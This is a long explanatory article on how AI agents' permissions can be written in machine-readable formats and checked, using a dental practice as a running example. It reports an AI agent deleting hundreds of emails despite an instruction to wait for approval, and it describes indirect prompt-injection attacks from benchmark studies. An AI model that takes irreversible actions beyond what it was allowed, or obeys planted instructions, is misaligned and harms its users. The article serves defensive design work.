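# Machine-readable permissions for AI agents and how non-experts can check them

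## What an agent's permissions are and who has to judge them

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act over several steps by calling tools, which are operations such as reading a calendar, sending a message or paying a bill. Permissions define which of these actions an agent may perform, on which data and under which conditions. If they are in a format that software can read, software can check every action against them before it happens. Operating systems have restricted programs in this way for decades. Unlike those programs, agents choose their next step as they go along. The person who has to decide what an agent may do has also often never configured a computer system.

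### How an agent uses tools

A language model on its own produces only text. It can draft a reminder to a patient, but a person has to send it; Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the user of such a model as its hands. Tools close the gap with a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out for the company's Claude models:

1. The agent's software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with the inputs that each tool takes.
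2. The model replies with a structured request: the name of one tool and a value for each input.
3. The software runs the operation.
4. The software sends the result back to the model, together with the conversation so far.
5. The model asks for another call or finishes.

The model never runs anything. Ordinary software sits between steps 2 and 3 and can block a call. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and several calls may finish before the customer's software receives any of them, so the provider must carry out any check on those calls.

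Many products now offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications with other systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, for instance on behalf of a calendar service. The agent's software sends the server a `tools/list` request and receives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema of its inputs. To use a tool, the agent's software sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and the input values. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The project's blog put monthly downloads of its main developer kits at close to half a billion in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

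The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how a model calls tools but leaves largely open how a person consents to those calls. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the model can discover and call tools by itself. A person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which is a recommendation rather than a requirement ("MUST"), and the protocol prescribes no particular way of asking. Two products that support MCP can therefore show their users very different permission requests, or none. Yan (2026) also points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description cover everything it does.

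### A dental practice with four rules

The manager of a hypothetical dental practice has no training in software or security and uses an agent with five tools: `read_calendar`, `read_contacts`, `read_patient_notes`, `send_message` and `pay_invoice`. The manager wants four rules to hold.

- R1: The agent may read the calendar and the contacts.
- R2: It may send a reminder only to the patient concerned.
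- R3: It may pay listed suppliers up to €200 per invoice and €500 per week.
- R4: It may read patient notes, but the notes never leave the practice.

These look alike on paper but need different checks. R1 can be checked from the tool's name alone. R2 depends on who receives the message and whose appointment it concerns. R3 needs a running total, since a third invoice of €180 is fine by itself but breaks the weekly limit after two others. R4 concerns what happens to information after a legitimate read, so checking any single call is not enough.

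### Permissions, policies and enforcement points

A permission is a statement that an agent may perform a given action on a given resource, possibly under conditions. R3 is a permission with conditions on the payee and the amounts. R4 combines a permission with a prohibition. The policy is the whole set of permissions and prohibitions used to decide each request, which here means all four rules. The access scope is the set of actions and data that the policy leaves available to the agent.

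A policy has no effect until software applies it. That software, called the enforcement point, checks each tool call against the policy before the call runs. With MCP, it can be a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the tool server. Yan built one that reads the list of tools when the agent discovers them, then forwards each call, blocks it, or shows the user a runtime prompt, a request to approve or deny one action while the agent is working. The check has to cover every route to the same effect, which security engineers call complete mediation. If the dental agent could also open a browser and log in to the practice's bank, it could make payments there, so even a careful check on `pay_invoice` would protect very little.

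Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorisation, which establishes whether the policy allows this particular action. The dental agent may hold a valid login to the payment service and still have no authority to pay a stranger.

Two principles guide how wide the scope should be. Least privilege means granting only the access that the task needs. An agent that is sending reminders, for example, doesn't need `pay_invoice`. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of GitHub, whose agent workflows run their MCP server read-only, send changes through a separate job with its own permissions, and use a list to decide which tools an agent can see. Default denial means that the enforcement point refuses any request that no permission covers. R1 to R4 don't let the agent write to a supplier, so default denial blocks a message to a supplier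 even though the manager never thought to forbid it. Yan's proxy applies a milder version and asks the user when no rule matches.

Both principles have drawbacks. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, is most useful when it has complete access to its owner's digital life. OpenClaw therefore runs commands on the owner's machine without approval prompts unless the owner tightens the setting. In the security documentation, its developers call this default a deliberate choice about convenience, but they also advise owners to start with the smallest access that still works.

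### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to tell it what not to do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent deleted hundreds of messages, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill the processes.

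Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the agent's software replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and Yue said the summary left out the instruction. This is her own diagnosis of a single accident, and she was not certain of it. She had earlier deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

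Later experiments partly support the diagnosis. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreates the case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which had tools to list, read and delete emails and an instruction to wait for approval. After compaction, the agent received a scripted message such as "continue", which told it to carry on but didn't authorise any deletion. It deleted emails in 30% of sessions. Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced this to 13%, so forgetting explains much of the problem but not all of it.

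Stronger models may well do better on that test, but they also lose rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in long runs with frontier agents, on average about one of three user rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The agents kept track of their goal and progress because they could reread their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Saving the full conversation to a file before each compaction did not consistently work better than the ordinary summary.

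After the deletions, OpenClaw apologised to Yue and reported that it had written her instruction into its memory as a hard rule. Like her original instruction, that rule is text that the model may or may not follow. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, that instructions in the prompt "shape what Claude tries to do", while the software applies separate allow, ask and deny rules that determine what can run. If an enforcement point had held an "ask" rule for the delete operation, it would have stopped the agent at the first email, whatever the summary contained.

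*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument against using a model as the guard. A guard that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still allows 1%, which an attacker can search for, and nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy. Instructions are still worth giving because they make bad calls rarer, as the drop from 30% to 13% shows. But the dental practice's manager needs more than a lower rate for R4, because even one leaked patient record is a breach.

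### Why the job falls to non-experts

Yue studies AI safety for a living. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, asked what hope everyone else has if a specialist has this much difficulty. One might answer that non-specialists should leave the matter to specialists, as they do with most software.

Setting permissions in advance works reasonably well for phone apps. The developer knows what the app is for and picks its permissions from a fixed list, and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that with agents there is no developer with a purpose in mind and no fixed program to inspect, only a request in ordinary language. They give the example "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", where GitLab is a site software teams use to track their work. The right policy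 for this request lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, and blocks access to everything else in the user's account. A request to summarize the same issue would need a different policy, and nobody could have written either policy before the user typed the request.

The right limits also differ between people who ask for the same thing. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a vendor that blocks an agent from sending passport details to any website except recognised airlines. This rule fails customers who book through a specialist travel agency, and also those who never want to share a passport number. They call such a rule a product-level policy, the same for every user, and contrast it with user-level policies. A software company could build sensible outer limits into a product for dental practices, but it could not know which suppliers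 this practice trusts, or that its manager is comfortable with €200 but not €2,000.

Setting an agent's limits is also a different role from giving it a task, even when one person does both. Michael and Roesner mention customer service agents, which serve many people with conflicting aims. If each customer's wishes determined what the agent could do, any customer could use it against the others.

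So the decision often falls to a non-expert overseer, a person without software or security training who sets, checks or approves what an agent may do. Such people usually know what should be allowed but not the terms systems use to describe it. The manager, for example, can say at once whether a reminder should go to a patient's sister. Yan describes the difficulty as more one of meaning than of number: users have to judge spending, publishing, deletion and access to private data from technical tool names that do not express those consequences, and the available tools may change during a task.

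### From the manager's words to a checked call

Several steps separate what a person wants from what the software blocks, and each can go wrong separately. Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed systems for user-level permissions, published between 2024 and 2026, and sorted their methods into three stages. The table lists the methods from least to most user control.

| Stage | What happens | Methods |
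|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user states a policy, and the system holds one internally | None; natural language; security labels such as "private" and "public"; a choice among fixed options; structured rules; arbitrary code |
| Derivation | The system turns the user's input into the internal policy | None; a model predicts the policy from the task or context; a model translates the user's statement; fixed software translates it; the system uses the statement exactly as given |
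| Enforcement | The system detects calls that break the policy | None; the tool provider's own checks; a model judges each call; a model writes checking code for each request; a model writes checking code once from the policy; software checks without AI; the user decides in real time |

For R3, the manager might type that the agent can pay the regular suppliers, up to €200 a bill and €500 a week. A model would translate that sentence into a structured rule with a list of payees and two limits, and software would then compare every `pay_invoice` call with the rule. If the model left out the weekly limit, the last stage would still work correctly, but the practice could spend more than €500 a week.

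Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities across the stages. Twelve of the 21 systems keep the user's effort low: six accept rules in natural language, five have a model predict the policy without asking the user for one, and one predicts it from a limited set of earlier decisions. Eleven specify their policies formally, in logic or a typed policy language, so that software can reason about them. Twelve enforce their policies deterministically, without relying on a model's judgement in the check. Michael and Roesner judge that none of the 21 fully achieves all three qualities, although they list one system, FORGE, under each.

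The paper names AC4A and PRUDENTIA as the systems that come closest to combining these qualities. AC4A lets users write rules in plain language or pick from options, but it gives no concrete formalism and relies on checks that tool providers supply, which may themselves use AI. PRUDENTIA has formal labels and deterministic enforcement, but it requires the user to decide at every query. The paper describes the combination as technically achievable, because systems with two of the qualities are common. For a non-expert, though, the qualities conflict. The method that saves the manager effort usually relies on a model to translate the manager's words into a policy, and the formal policy that would reveal the model's mistake is in a notation that the manager cannot read.

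The same 21 systems have other gaps. None comes with a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission after first setting it, though most of the five commercial agents in the same study do. Nearly all the designs also assume that the company running the model is trustworthy. This assumption matters for R4 because, if the practice's model runs on a provider's servers, the result of `read_patient_notes` leaves the practice at step 4 of the loop, before any call to `send_message`. Only one of the 21, GAAP, addresses this. Taken literally, R4 then forbids the agent to read the notes unless the model runs on the practice's own machines, so the manager has to decide whether the provider counts as "outside" before anyone can write the rule down.

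## Choosing a format and writing the permissions down

The dental practice's four rules are in English, but an enforcement point can only compare values such as a tool's name, an amount or a recipient. Someone has to translate the rules into a machine-readable format, and the choice of format limits what the software can check. For example, a format with no field for amounts cannot express a €200 limit. More detailed formats can capture more of what the manager meant, but they need more facts about the practice and someone to keep those facts up to date.

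### Lists of tools and OAuth scopes

The shortest policy is a list of tool names. It satisfies R1 but not R3, because it can allow or block `pay_invoice` but can't limit whom the agent pays or how much.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, measured the effects of this coarseness using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the emails and web pages they read (indirect prompt injection). One defence they tested asks a model which tools a task needs and removes the rest. It stopped fewer attacks and spoiled more legitimate tasks than their own system, Progent, which also checks the values that the agent passes to each tool.

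OAuth scopes work at a similar level. OAuth is the standard that lets a person give one application limited access to an account elsewhere without sharing the password. The application requests scopes, which are named bundles of access such as "read calendar". The person consents, and the application receives a token to present with every request. The service that holds the data checks the token, so a scope limits the agent even if the agent's own software checks nothing. A read-only calendar scope is therefore worth having for R1 whatever other format the practice uses. But the manager can only choose from the scopes the service offers.

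*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) describes a token as the answer to a standing question of whether a given party may access a given resource. The service issues the token before use, and the token does not record how much the agent has already spent.

In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published an extension for more detailed permissions called Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). It adds a structured object to the request. The service defines the object's type, which determines the details it can contain. For a payment, these could be the payee and the amount, so a bank could enforce "pay Dentalia €180" itself. The bank could enforce a weekly limit only if it also offered a field for one and tracked the total.

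### Rules on a tool's arguments

A Progent rule has four parts: an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback that says what happens to a blocked call. Conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, match text patterns, and combine with "and", "or" and "not". In the paper's notation, leaving out the fallback where the default applies, R1 to R3 look roughly like this:

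```
# R1
allow  read_calendar  when { true }
allow  read_contacts  when { true }

# R2, for one reminder only
allow  send_message   when { to == "555-0142" }

# R3, without the weekly limit
allow  pay_invoice    when { payee in ["Dentalia", "MedSupply"]
                             and amount <= 200 }
forbid pay_invoice    when { 200 < amount },
                      fallback request user inspection
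```

For each call, Progent collects the rules for that tool and tests the forbid rules before the allow rules. The call runs only if no forbid condition holds and at least one allow condition does. An invoice of €180 from Dentalia passes. An invoice of €250 matches the forbid rule, so the manager has to decide. A €50 invoice from an unknown firm matches no rule, so Progent blocks it by default.

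The three fallbacks are to stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. The default is the error message, which includes the reason and an instruction to try other tools or arguments, so one blocked call doesn't end the task. In the published algorithm, a rule's own fallback runs only when a forbid rule matches. R3 needs its last rule because otherwise the agent would get an error for the €250 invoice and the manager would not be told.

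R2 is hard to express in Progent because "the patient concerned" depends on which appointment the message is about, and Progent's conditions can refer only to the call's own arguments and fixed values. Adding a `patient_phone` argument with the condition `to == patient_phone` would not help, because the agent fills in both arguments.

Progent has a model write a new policy for each task. The model drafts the first version from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has read anything an attacker could have altered. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the call's result. It reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it decides that an update might be needed.

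A proposed policy update may come from a model that an attacker has misled, so ordinary software checks it. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, tests whether the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. If so, the update is a narrowing and takes effect at once. Otherwise it is an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's access can shrink but not grow between approvals.

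For R2, the model could start with a rule that allows messages to any number, then narrow it to one number after reading the appointment. It could also imitate R3's weekly limit by lowering the maximum to €140 after two payments of €180. The solver would confirm that the new rule is narrower, but it would not check the subtraction or detect that the model did not lower the limit.

With gpt-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user. The first policy, without updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

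Because gpt-4o dates from 2024, using it as the baseline makes the defence look somewhat more effective than it would with a newer model. Against Claude Sonnet 4, which is newer, only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. The relative reduction is still large, but the absolute reduction is smaller.

No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. This is weak evidence about the dental practice, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never leave the recipient of a money transfer unrestricted and would spot a malicious address. The workload does look manageable, since only 6% of updates were expansions.

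Two kinds of failure remain. Most of the successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, and the model included those tools in the policy. The policy also can't block attacks that stay within the task. The team left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, equally legitimate hotel. Similarly, an agent tricked into buying from the more expensive of two listed suppliers still complies with R3.

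Progent also accepts fixed policies that apply to every task, in layers with an order of priority. A vendor could write one layer and the practice another, and no task policy can override a prohibition in either. Task policies can't override an "allow" in a fixed layer either, so if the practice put R3 there as an allow rule, the agent could pay invoices during a task that is only about reminders. It is safer to write the limits as prohibitions in the fixed layer (no payments over €200 or to anyone not on the list) and let each task's policy decide whether the agent may pay at all.

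### Permissions on a tree of resources

A rule on a tool's arguments applies only to that tool, so a rule on `read_calendar` does not restrict an agent that opens the calendar in a browser. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead, so one permission applies however the agent reaches the data.

Each application defines its data as a tree. For a calendar, the levels might be year, month and day. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action and covers everything below that place. An example is `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with `read`. A question mark stands for any value, so the calendar half of R1 is `Year(?)` with `read`.

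The application also supplies two functions. The permission function takes a call with its actual arguments and returns the permissions that the call needs. `resource_difference(Need, Have)` returns the part of the need that a granted permission leaves uncovered. Suppose the manager has granted read access to January 2026, and the agent asks for all appointments from 1 January to 15 February:

1. The permission function returns January and February. A more precise one would return 46 single days.
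2. AC4A subtracts the granted permission for January.
3. February is left over, so AC4A refuses the call.

AC4A repeats this for each action, so permission to read something never counts as permission to change it. The dashboard shows the user the leftover part. For a non-expert, this is much better than a bare "access denied" because it shows which permission is missing. If the function returns more than is missing, a legitimate call fails, but nothing leaks.

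AC4A relies on the permission function being correct but cannot check it. If a calendar's developer wrote a function that reports only January for the call above, the agent would see February as well.

For web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to places in the tree, and AC4A covers the forbidden parts with a dark box before the agent sees the page. Parts that match no entry stay visible, so the default here is to allow, and a website redesign can expose data even if nobody changes a permission. Sharma and Grossman call the upkeep of these mappings the most significant practical limitation. But anyone can write such a file, and Sharma and Grossman made one for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's involvement.

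AC4A cannot yet compare amounts. To allow a checkout below $200, the developer would have to create a separate place in the tree for "checkout under $200", so R3 would work only if someone had anticipated the practice's threshold. The usual actions are also broad, since "write" covers both changing and deleting an appointment. Permissions last until the user removes them, and removing one does not block access that an overlapping permission still allows. The only evidence so far is two demonstrations, a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, in which the researchers deliberately triggered the forbidden requests. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works but give no error rate.

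### General policy languages

Companies already control access to their software with general policy languages such as Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed and released as open source. Shi and colleagues argue that these languages do not suit agents, whose needs change during a task. This is a fair objection to using one fixed policy for every task, but it matters less for the practice's four rules, which are meant to stay the same across tasks.

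A Cedar request has four parts: who is acting (the principal), the action, the resource, and a context with further facts. Cedar also uses data about the practice, such as which suppliers belong to the approved list. R1 to R3 become:

```
// R1
permit (
  principal == Agent::"practice",
  action in [Action::"read_calendar", Action::"read_contacts"],
  resource
);

// R2
permit (
  principal == Agent::"practice",
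  action == Action::"send_message",
  resource
) when { resource == context.appointment.patient };

// R3 (amounts in cents)
permit (
  principal == Agent::"practice",
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource in SupplierList::"approved"
) when {
  context.amount <= 20000 &&
  context.paid_this_week + context.amount <= 50000
};
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` policy matches and no `forbid` policy does. Otherwise, it denies the request. The order of the policies makes no difference, so the manager can add `forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_invoice", resource);` during a dispute over bills, and no other line will override it.

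A schema lists the kinds of things that exist and the facts that come with each action:

```
entity SupplierList;
entity Supplier in [SupplierList];
action pay_invoice appliesTo {
  principal: Agent,
  resource: Supplier,
  context: { amount: Long, paid_this_week: Long }
};
```

Given a schema, Cedar's validator catches misspellings such as `context.amuont` before the policy goes into use. This check matters because Cedar skips any policy that causes an error when evaluated. Somebody soon complains if a typo stops a `permit` from granting access, but perhaps nobody notices if it stops a `forbid` from blocking access.

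Cedar can express R2 as a relation, but the enforcement point has to supply the facts by looking up the appointment in the calendar and working out which patient a phone number belongs to. If it takes `context.appointment` from the agent, the policy only compares two of the agent's own values. The rule also checks only the recipient, not the text, so the agent could send the right patient anything. Replacing `send_message` with a narrower tool, `send_reminder(appointment_id)`, solves both problems, because the tool takes the recipient from the calendar and fills in a standard text. A plain tool list is then enough for R2, and changing the tool is often less work than writing a more complex policy.

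R3 has a similar gap. Cedar can add this invoice to the week's total, but it doesn't store that total between requests, so another program must keep it and pass it in. If the practice has already paid €320 and two invoices of €180 arrive together, Cedar would check each one against the same €320 and allow both, bringing the total paid to €680.

Cedar has no loops or general pattern matching, so analysis software can answer questions about every possible request, such as whether any payment over €200 would be allowed. The manager is unlikely to write Cedar by hand. A model can draft it from ordinary prose, but checking that the draft matches the prose is a separate problem.

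Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent (OPA) project, is a common alternative. It is more flexible than Cedar, which makes it harder to analyse.

### Declarations by tool makers and websites

So far the rules have come from the practice or someone acting for it. Tool makers and website owners also publish machine-readable statements, some of which bind the agent while others only inform it.

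In MCP, a tool's developer can attach annotations, which are hints about whether the tool only reads, whether it may destroy data, whether repeating a call changes anything further, and whether it reaches outside systems. If the developer gives no hints, the default values describe a tool that can change and destroy things. The specification tells client software to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A product can use annotations to decide when to show a runtime prompt, but they don't restrict what the tool does. If a careless or dishonest developer marked `pay_invoice` as read-only, calling it would still move money.

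AgentBound goes further for the same kind of server by enforcing its manifest. The manifest, modeled on those of Android apps, lists the access that an MCP server needs, such as files or network connections, and a separate engine confines the server to that list. The server's own code needs no changes. AgentBound limits the server's access to the computer but not how the agent uses the server. For example, a payment server needs a connection to the bank, and the agent could still use that connection to pay a stranger instead of a supplier. AgentBound therefore protects the practice from a malicious tool but does nothing for R3.

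Website owners have a different concern, namely how other people's agents behave on their pages. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called `agent-permissions.json`, which the owner puts at a fixed location on the site. It has two kinds of rules:

- Resource rules name an interaction, the page elements concerned, and whether agents may perform it. They can add conditions, such as a human's confirmation before the agent follows a link, or at most ten clicks an hour on the "Post" button.
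- Action guidelines are sentences for the model to read, for instance that an agent creating an account must end its username in "_bot".

The file can also point agents to an MCP server or another interface that the owner would rather they used.

The agent's browser software can check resource rules before each click and enforce them whatever the model attempts. Guidelines go into the model's prompt, and the model may not follow them, as with any instruction there. A hostile site can also use guidelines for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise agent developers to treat the file as untrusted input.

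Agent developers don't have to read the file. Marro and colleagues deliberately made this voluntary, following the model of `robots.txt`, which websites have used since 1994 to tell web crawlers which pages to leave alone. The large search engines follow `robots.txt`, but many data scrapers ignore it. Marro and colleagues expect shops, booking pages and documentation sites to benefit from the new file because it lets them block only the agents that break the rules. Sites that depend on advertising have less reason to welcome agents.

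For the dental practice, such a file can only add limits on what the agent may do. Even if a supplier's website allows agents to place orders, R3 still determines whether the agent may spend the practice's money.

### What the IETF drafts propose

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 are IETF Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which expire after at most six months. Those below are all individual drafts, which reflect their authors' views and which the IETF has not adopted as standards. Some are labeled "Standards Track", but that is the status the author hopes for. On the IETF's page for Agent Operation Authorization, the publication stream and responsible director fields are empty, and the consensus field reads "Unknown".

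| Draft | Subject | Revision | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Definition Language (ADL) | Description of an agent, including its permissions | 02, March 2026 | 19 September 2026 |
| Agent Operation Authorization | A user's signed consent to a policy | 02, March 2026 | 17 September 2026 |
| AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework | Combining OAuth extensions for agents | 00, July 2026 | 7 January 2027 |
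| Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP) | Decisions on single actions, with budgets and approvals | 02, September 2026 | 5 March 2027 |

The two March revisions have thus passed their expiry dates. A practice that buys a product "based on an IETF draft" should ask which revision the vendor means.

*Agent Definition Language (ADL)* (Nederveld, 2026) defines a single file in which a provider describes an agent. Under the February revision, anything the file does not grant is denied, and prohibitions override grants. The software running the agent must enforce these limits and warn the user if it cannot enforce one. The permissions cover network hosts, files, environment variables, commands and computing resources, which suits an IT department. The file can cap memory but not spending, and a tool's `requires_confirmation` setting is either on or off, so it cannot require confirmation only for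 payments above, say, €200. Adopters should first read the patent disclosure that Nederveld's company, Ironstead Group (2026), has filed on the draft.

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) describes how to prove that a user consented. In its example, a user asks an agent to add something cheap to a shopping cart on the night of 11 November. The agent turns this request into a policy in Rego and sends it to an authorisation server, which shows the user a readable version. When the user clicks "Allow", the server issues a signed token that refers to the policy and records the displayed text. The February revision also keeps a record of the user's words and the defaults the system filled in, such as "cheap" meaning $50.

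The example also shows that a policy can differ from what the user consented to. The user confirms "Add items under $50 to cart", but the proposed policy allows any transaction up to and including $50 and doesn't mention a cart. The token's expiry time covers the deadline, but the policy alone would let the agent buy something for exactly $50. A signature proves what the user saw, but not that the policy means the same thing.

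AADP addresses the gap that Cedar leaves in R3. Saha separates a decision point, which keeps the policy, the budgets and the approvals, from the enforcement points that carry out actions. A payment of €180 goes as follows:

1. The enforcement point asks for a decision and gives the payee and the amount.
2. The decision point checks the policy and the budget, reserves €180, records the intended payment and returns a permit.
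3. The enforcement point pays the invoice.
4. It reports success, failure, a timeout or "not attempted".

The reservation in step 2 is atomic, so two requests cannot reserve the same money. In the earlier case with €320 already paid, the first invoice of €180 uses up the weekly budget, and the second is refused with the reason `budget_exhausted`. Differently named tools can share one budget, so adding a second payment tool would not add another €500.

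Crashes are harder to handle because if the enforcement point fails between paying and reporting, nobody knows whether the money went out. Saha forbids a retry unless the enforcement point can confirm that the first attempt had no effect. Under the draft, the decision point also releases a reservation if the permit's deadline passes without a report. A payment that went out just before a crash could therefore be missing from the weekly total, so the practice would still have to compare the records with its bank statement.

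The decision point checks an action against its fixed limits before asking anyone for approval, so a busy manager is never asked to approve an invoice that the policy would refuse anyway. Each approval has a deadline and can be used only once, and the decision point checks the action again before it runs.

The draft is less clear about irreversible actions. Its abstract prohibits running them without a person, but the detailed requirement covers only the level called "auto". A separate level lets actions run automatically within a budget. If the prohibition also covers that level, the manager would have to approve every bank transfer that the practice cannot reverse, and R3 would lose most of its use.

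AADP doesn't prescribe a policy language or an approval screen, so Cedar could supply its rules. Its guarantees assume a trustworthy enforcement point that performs the same action it submitted for a decision. A March 2026 revision of the DAAP draft, hosted by the IETF (2026), also adds spending limits to individual grants and can use Cedar or OPA for its policies.

### Which format can hold which rule

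The table compares the formats on the four rules. "Yes" means the format can state the rule, provided the enforcement point covers every route.

| Format | R1: read calendar and contacts | R2: only the patient concerned | R3: €200 per invoice, €500 per week | R4: notes never leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list or OAuth scope | Yes | No: no place for a recipient | No: no amounts and no count | No: covers access, not later use |
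| Rich Authorization Requests | Yes, if the service defines the type | One named recipient at a time | Single amounts only; a total needs the service's own counter | No: same reason as for scopes |
| Progent | Yes | One reminder at a time: conditions cannot refer to the calendar | Payees and €200 only: each check covers one call | No: conditions do not cover where a text came from |
| AC4A | Yes, including web pages with a mapping | Named patients only: no relation to an appointment | No: cannot compare amounts or add them up | No: does not track data after a read |
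| Cedar | Yes | Yes, if the enforcement point looks up the appointment | Yes, if another program keeps the total safely | Only crudely: can forbid all messages once a flag shows that the agent has read notes |
| AADP | Yes, through the policy behind it | Depends on the policy language behind it | Yes: reserves money before each payment | No: decides on actions and does not follow data |
| `agent-permissions.json` | No: covers only the site owner's pages | No: same reason | No: limits the number of clicks, not sums | No: governs behaviour on the page |

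No format in the table handles R4 well. It needs a different kind of check, one that follows the data.

A combination of formats works best for the practice's R1 to R3. For R1, a read-only OAuth scope makes the calendar service itself reject changes. The narrow `send_reminder` tool handles R2, and a Cedar policy handles R3, with a counter that reserves money before each payment. The vendor would build most of this once for all its customers, and the manager would supply the list of suppliers and the two amounts.

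That list then needs as much protection as the policy itself. If the agent has a tool for adding suppliers, it can add a stranger to the list and pay them €200, and the payment will pass every check.

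## Grouping tools by consequences that non-experts recognise

The dental practice's agent has only five tools, so its manager could set a rule for each. Most agents have many more. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a median of 11 tools per server across all the remote servers its authors could reach in the official MCP registry in July 2026. An agent connected to five servers of that size would have 55 tools. The manager can guess what `pay_invoice` does, but not whether `sync_ledger` moves money or `archive_thread` is reversible. OAuth scopes reduce the number of decisions, but a scope called "write" could cover both adding an appointment and deleting one.

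A consequence category groups actions that have the same kind of effect, such as spending money, under a plain-language name. The manager can then set one rule for every action that spends money, whichever service provides the tool. Phone makers tried grouping permissions long before agents existed, with mixed results.

### What phone permissions showed

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, under large headings such as "Your personal information". Android 2.2 had 134 permissions. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported a survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions when installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory participants didn't know the list existed. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three of their questions about what permissions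 allow.

Some of the errors came from the headings. The permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card, while 35% chose the correct answer. In the laboratory, one participant thought that "Personal Information" included passwords.

Felt and colleagues nevertheless recommended keeping categories because they reduce the number of warnings. They recommended giving the categories clearer names, describing risks instead of technical resources, and keeping the list short enough to remember. Only nine of the 25 laboratory participants could correctly tell whether an app on their own phone could send text messages. To rule this out, participants needed to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts.

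In 2015, Android switched to asking for permissions while the app runs, one group at a time. For *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021), Shen, Wei and colleagues showed 359 Android and iPhone users four such requests each. Only 6.1% correctly identified everything that all four allowed. On Android, 80.5% understood the location request, but only 8.3% understood the contacts request, which also reveals the user's Google email address. Users tended to understand groups with more permissions less well, but with so few groups the correlation was not statistically significant.

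Better wording seems to help people understand permissions. After Apple added an "only while in use" option to its location request, more than 80% of iPhone respondents understood that "always allow" included background access. In a study done before the option existed, only 17% of users knew that apps in the background could have the same access as apps in use.

### Yan's labels and categories

Yan applies the idea to agents by giving each tool three kinds of label:

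- Action type is what the tool can do, such as read, create, modify, delete, send, spend or run a program. A tool can have several action types.
- Data sensitivity is whether the tool handles health, financial, location or identity data, or personal communications.
- Externality is whether the effects stay in the user's own environment or reach other people, money or the physical world.

Action type and data sensitivity are separate because a harmless kind of action can involve sensitive data, as when an agent reads a bank record.

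Users see four categories built from these labels, rather than the labels themselves: spend money, send or publish information, delete something, and access private information. For each category, they choose "allow", "ask" or "never". Each choice is a standing rule, set in advance for all actions of that kind.

Four rules are few enough to remember, but they don't cover every action. In Yan's experiment with 113 participants, five of the 18 scripted actions belonged to no category and ran automatically, including a correction to the time of a calendar event. Deciding which actions belong in a category also takes judgement. Yan counted "Read your private messages" as access to private information, but not "Search your inbox for those trip confirmations". The experiment didn't quiz participants on what each category covered, so nobody yet knows whether "access private information" misleads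 people as Android's "Personal Information" did.

### How the rules apply to a call

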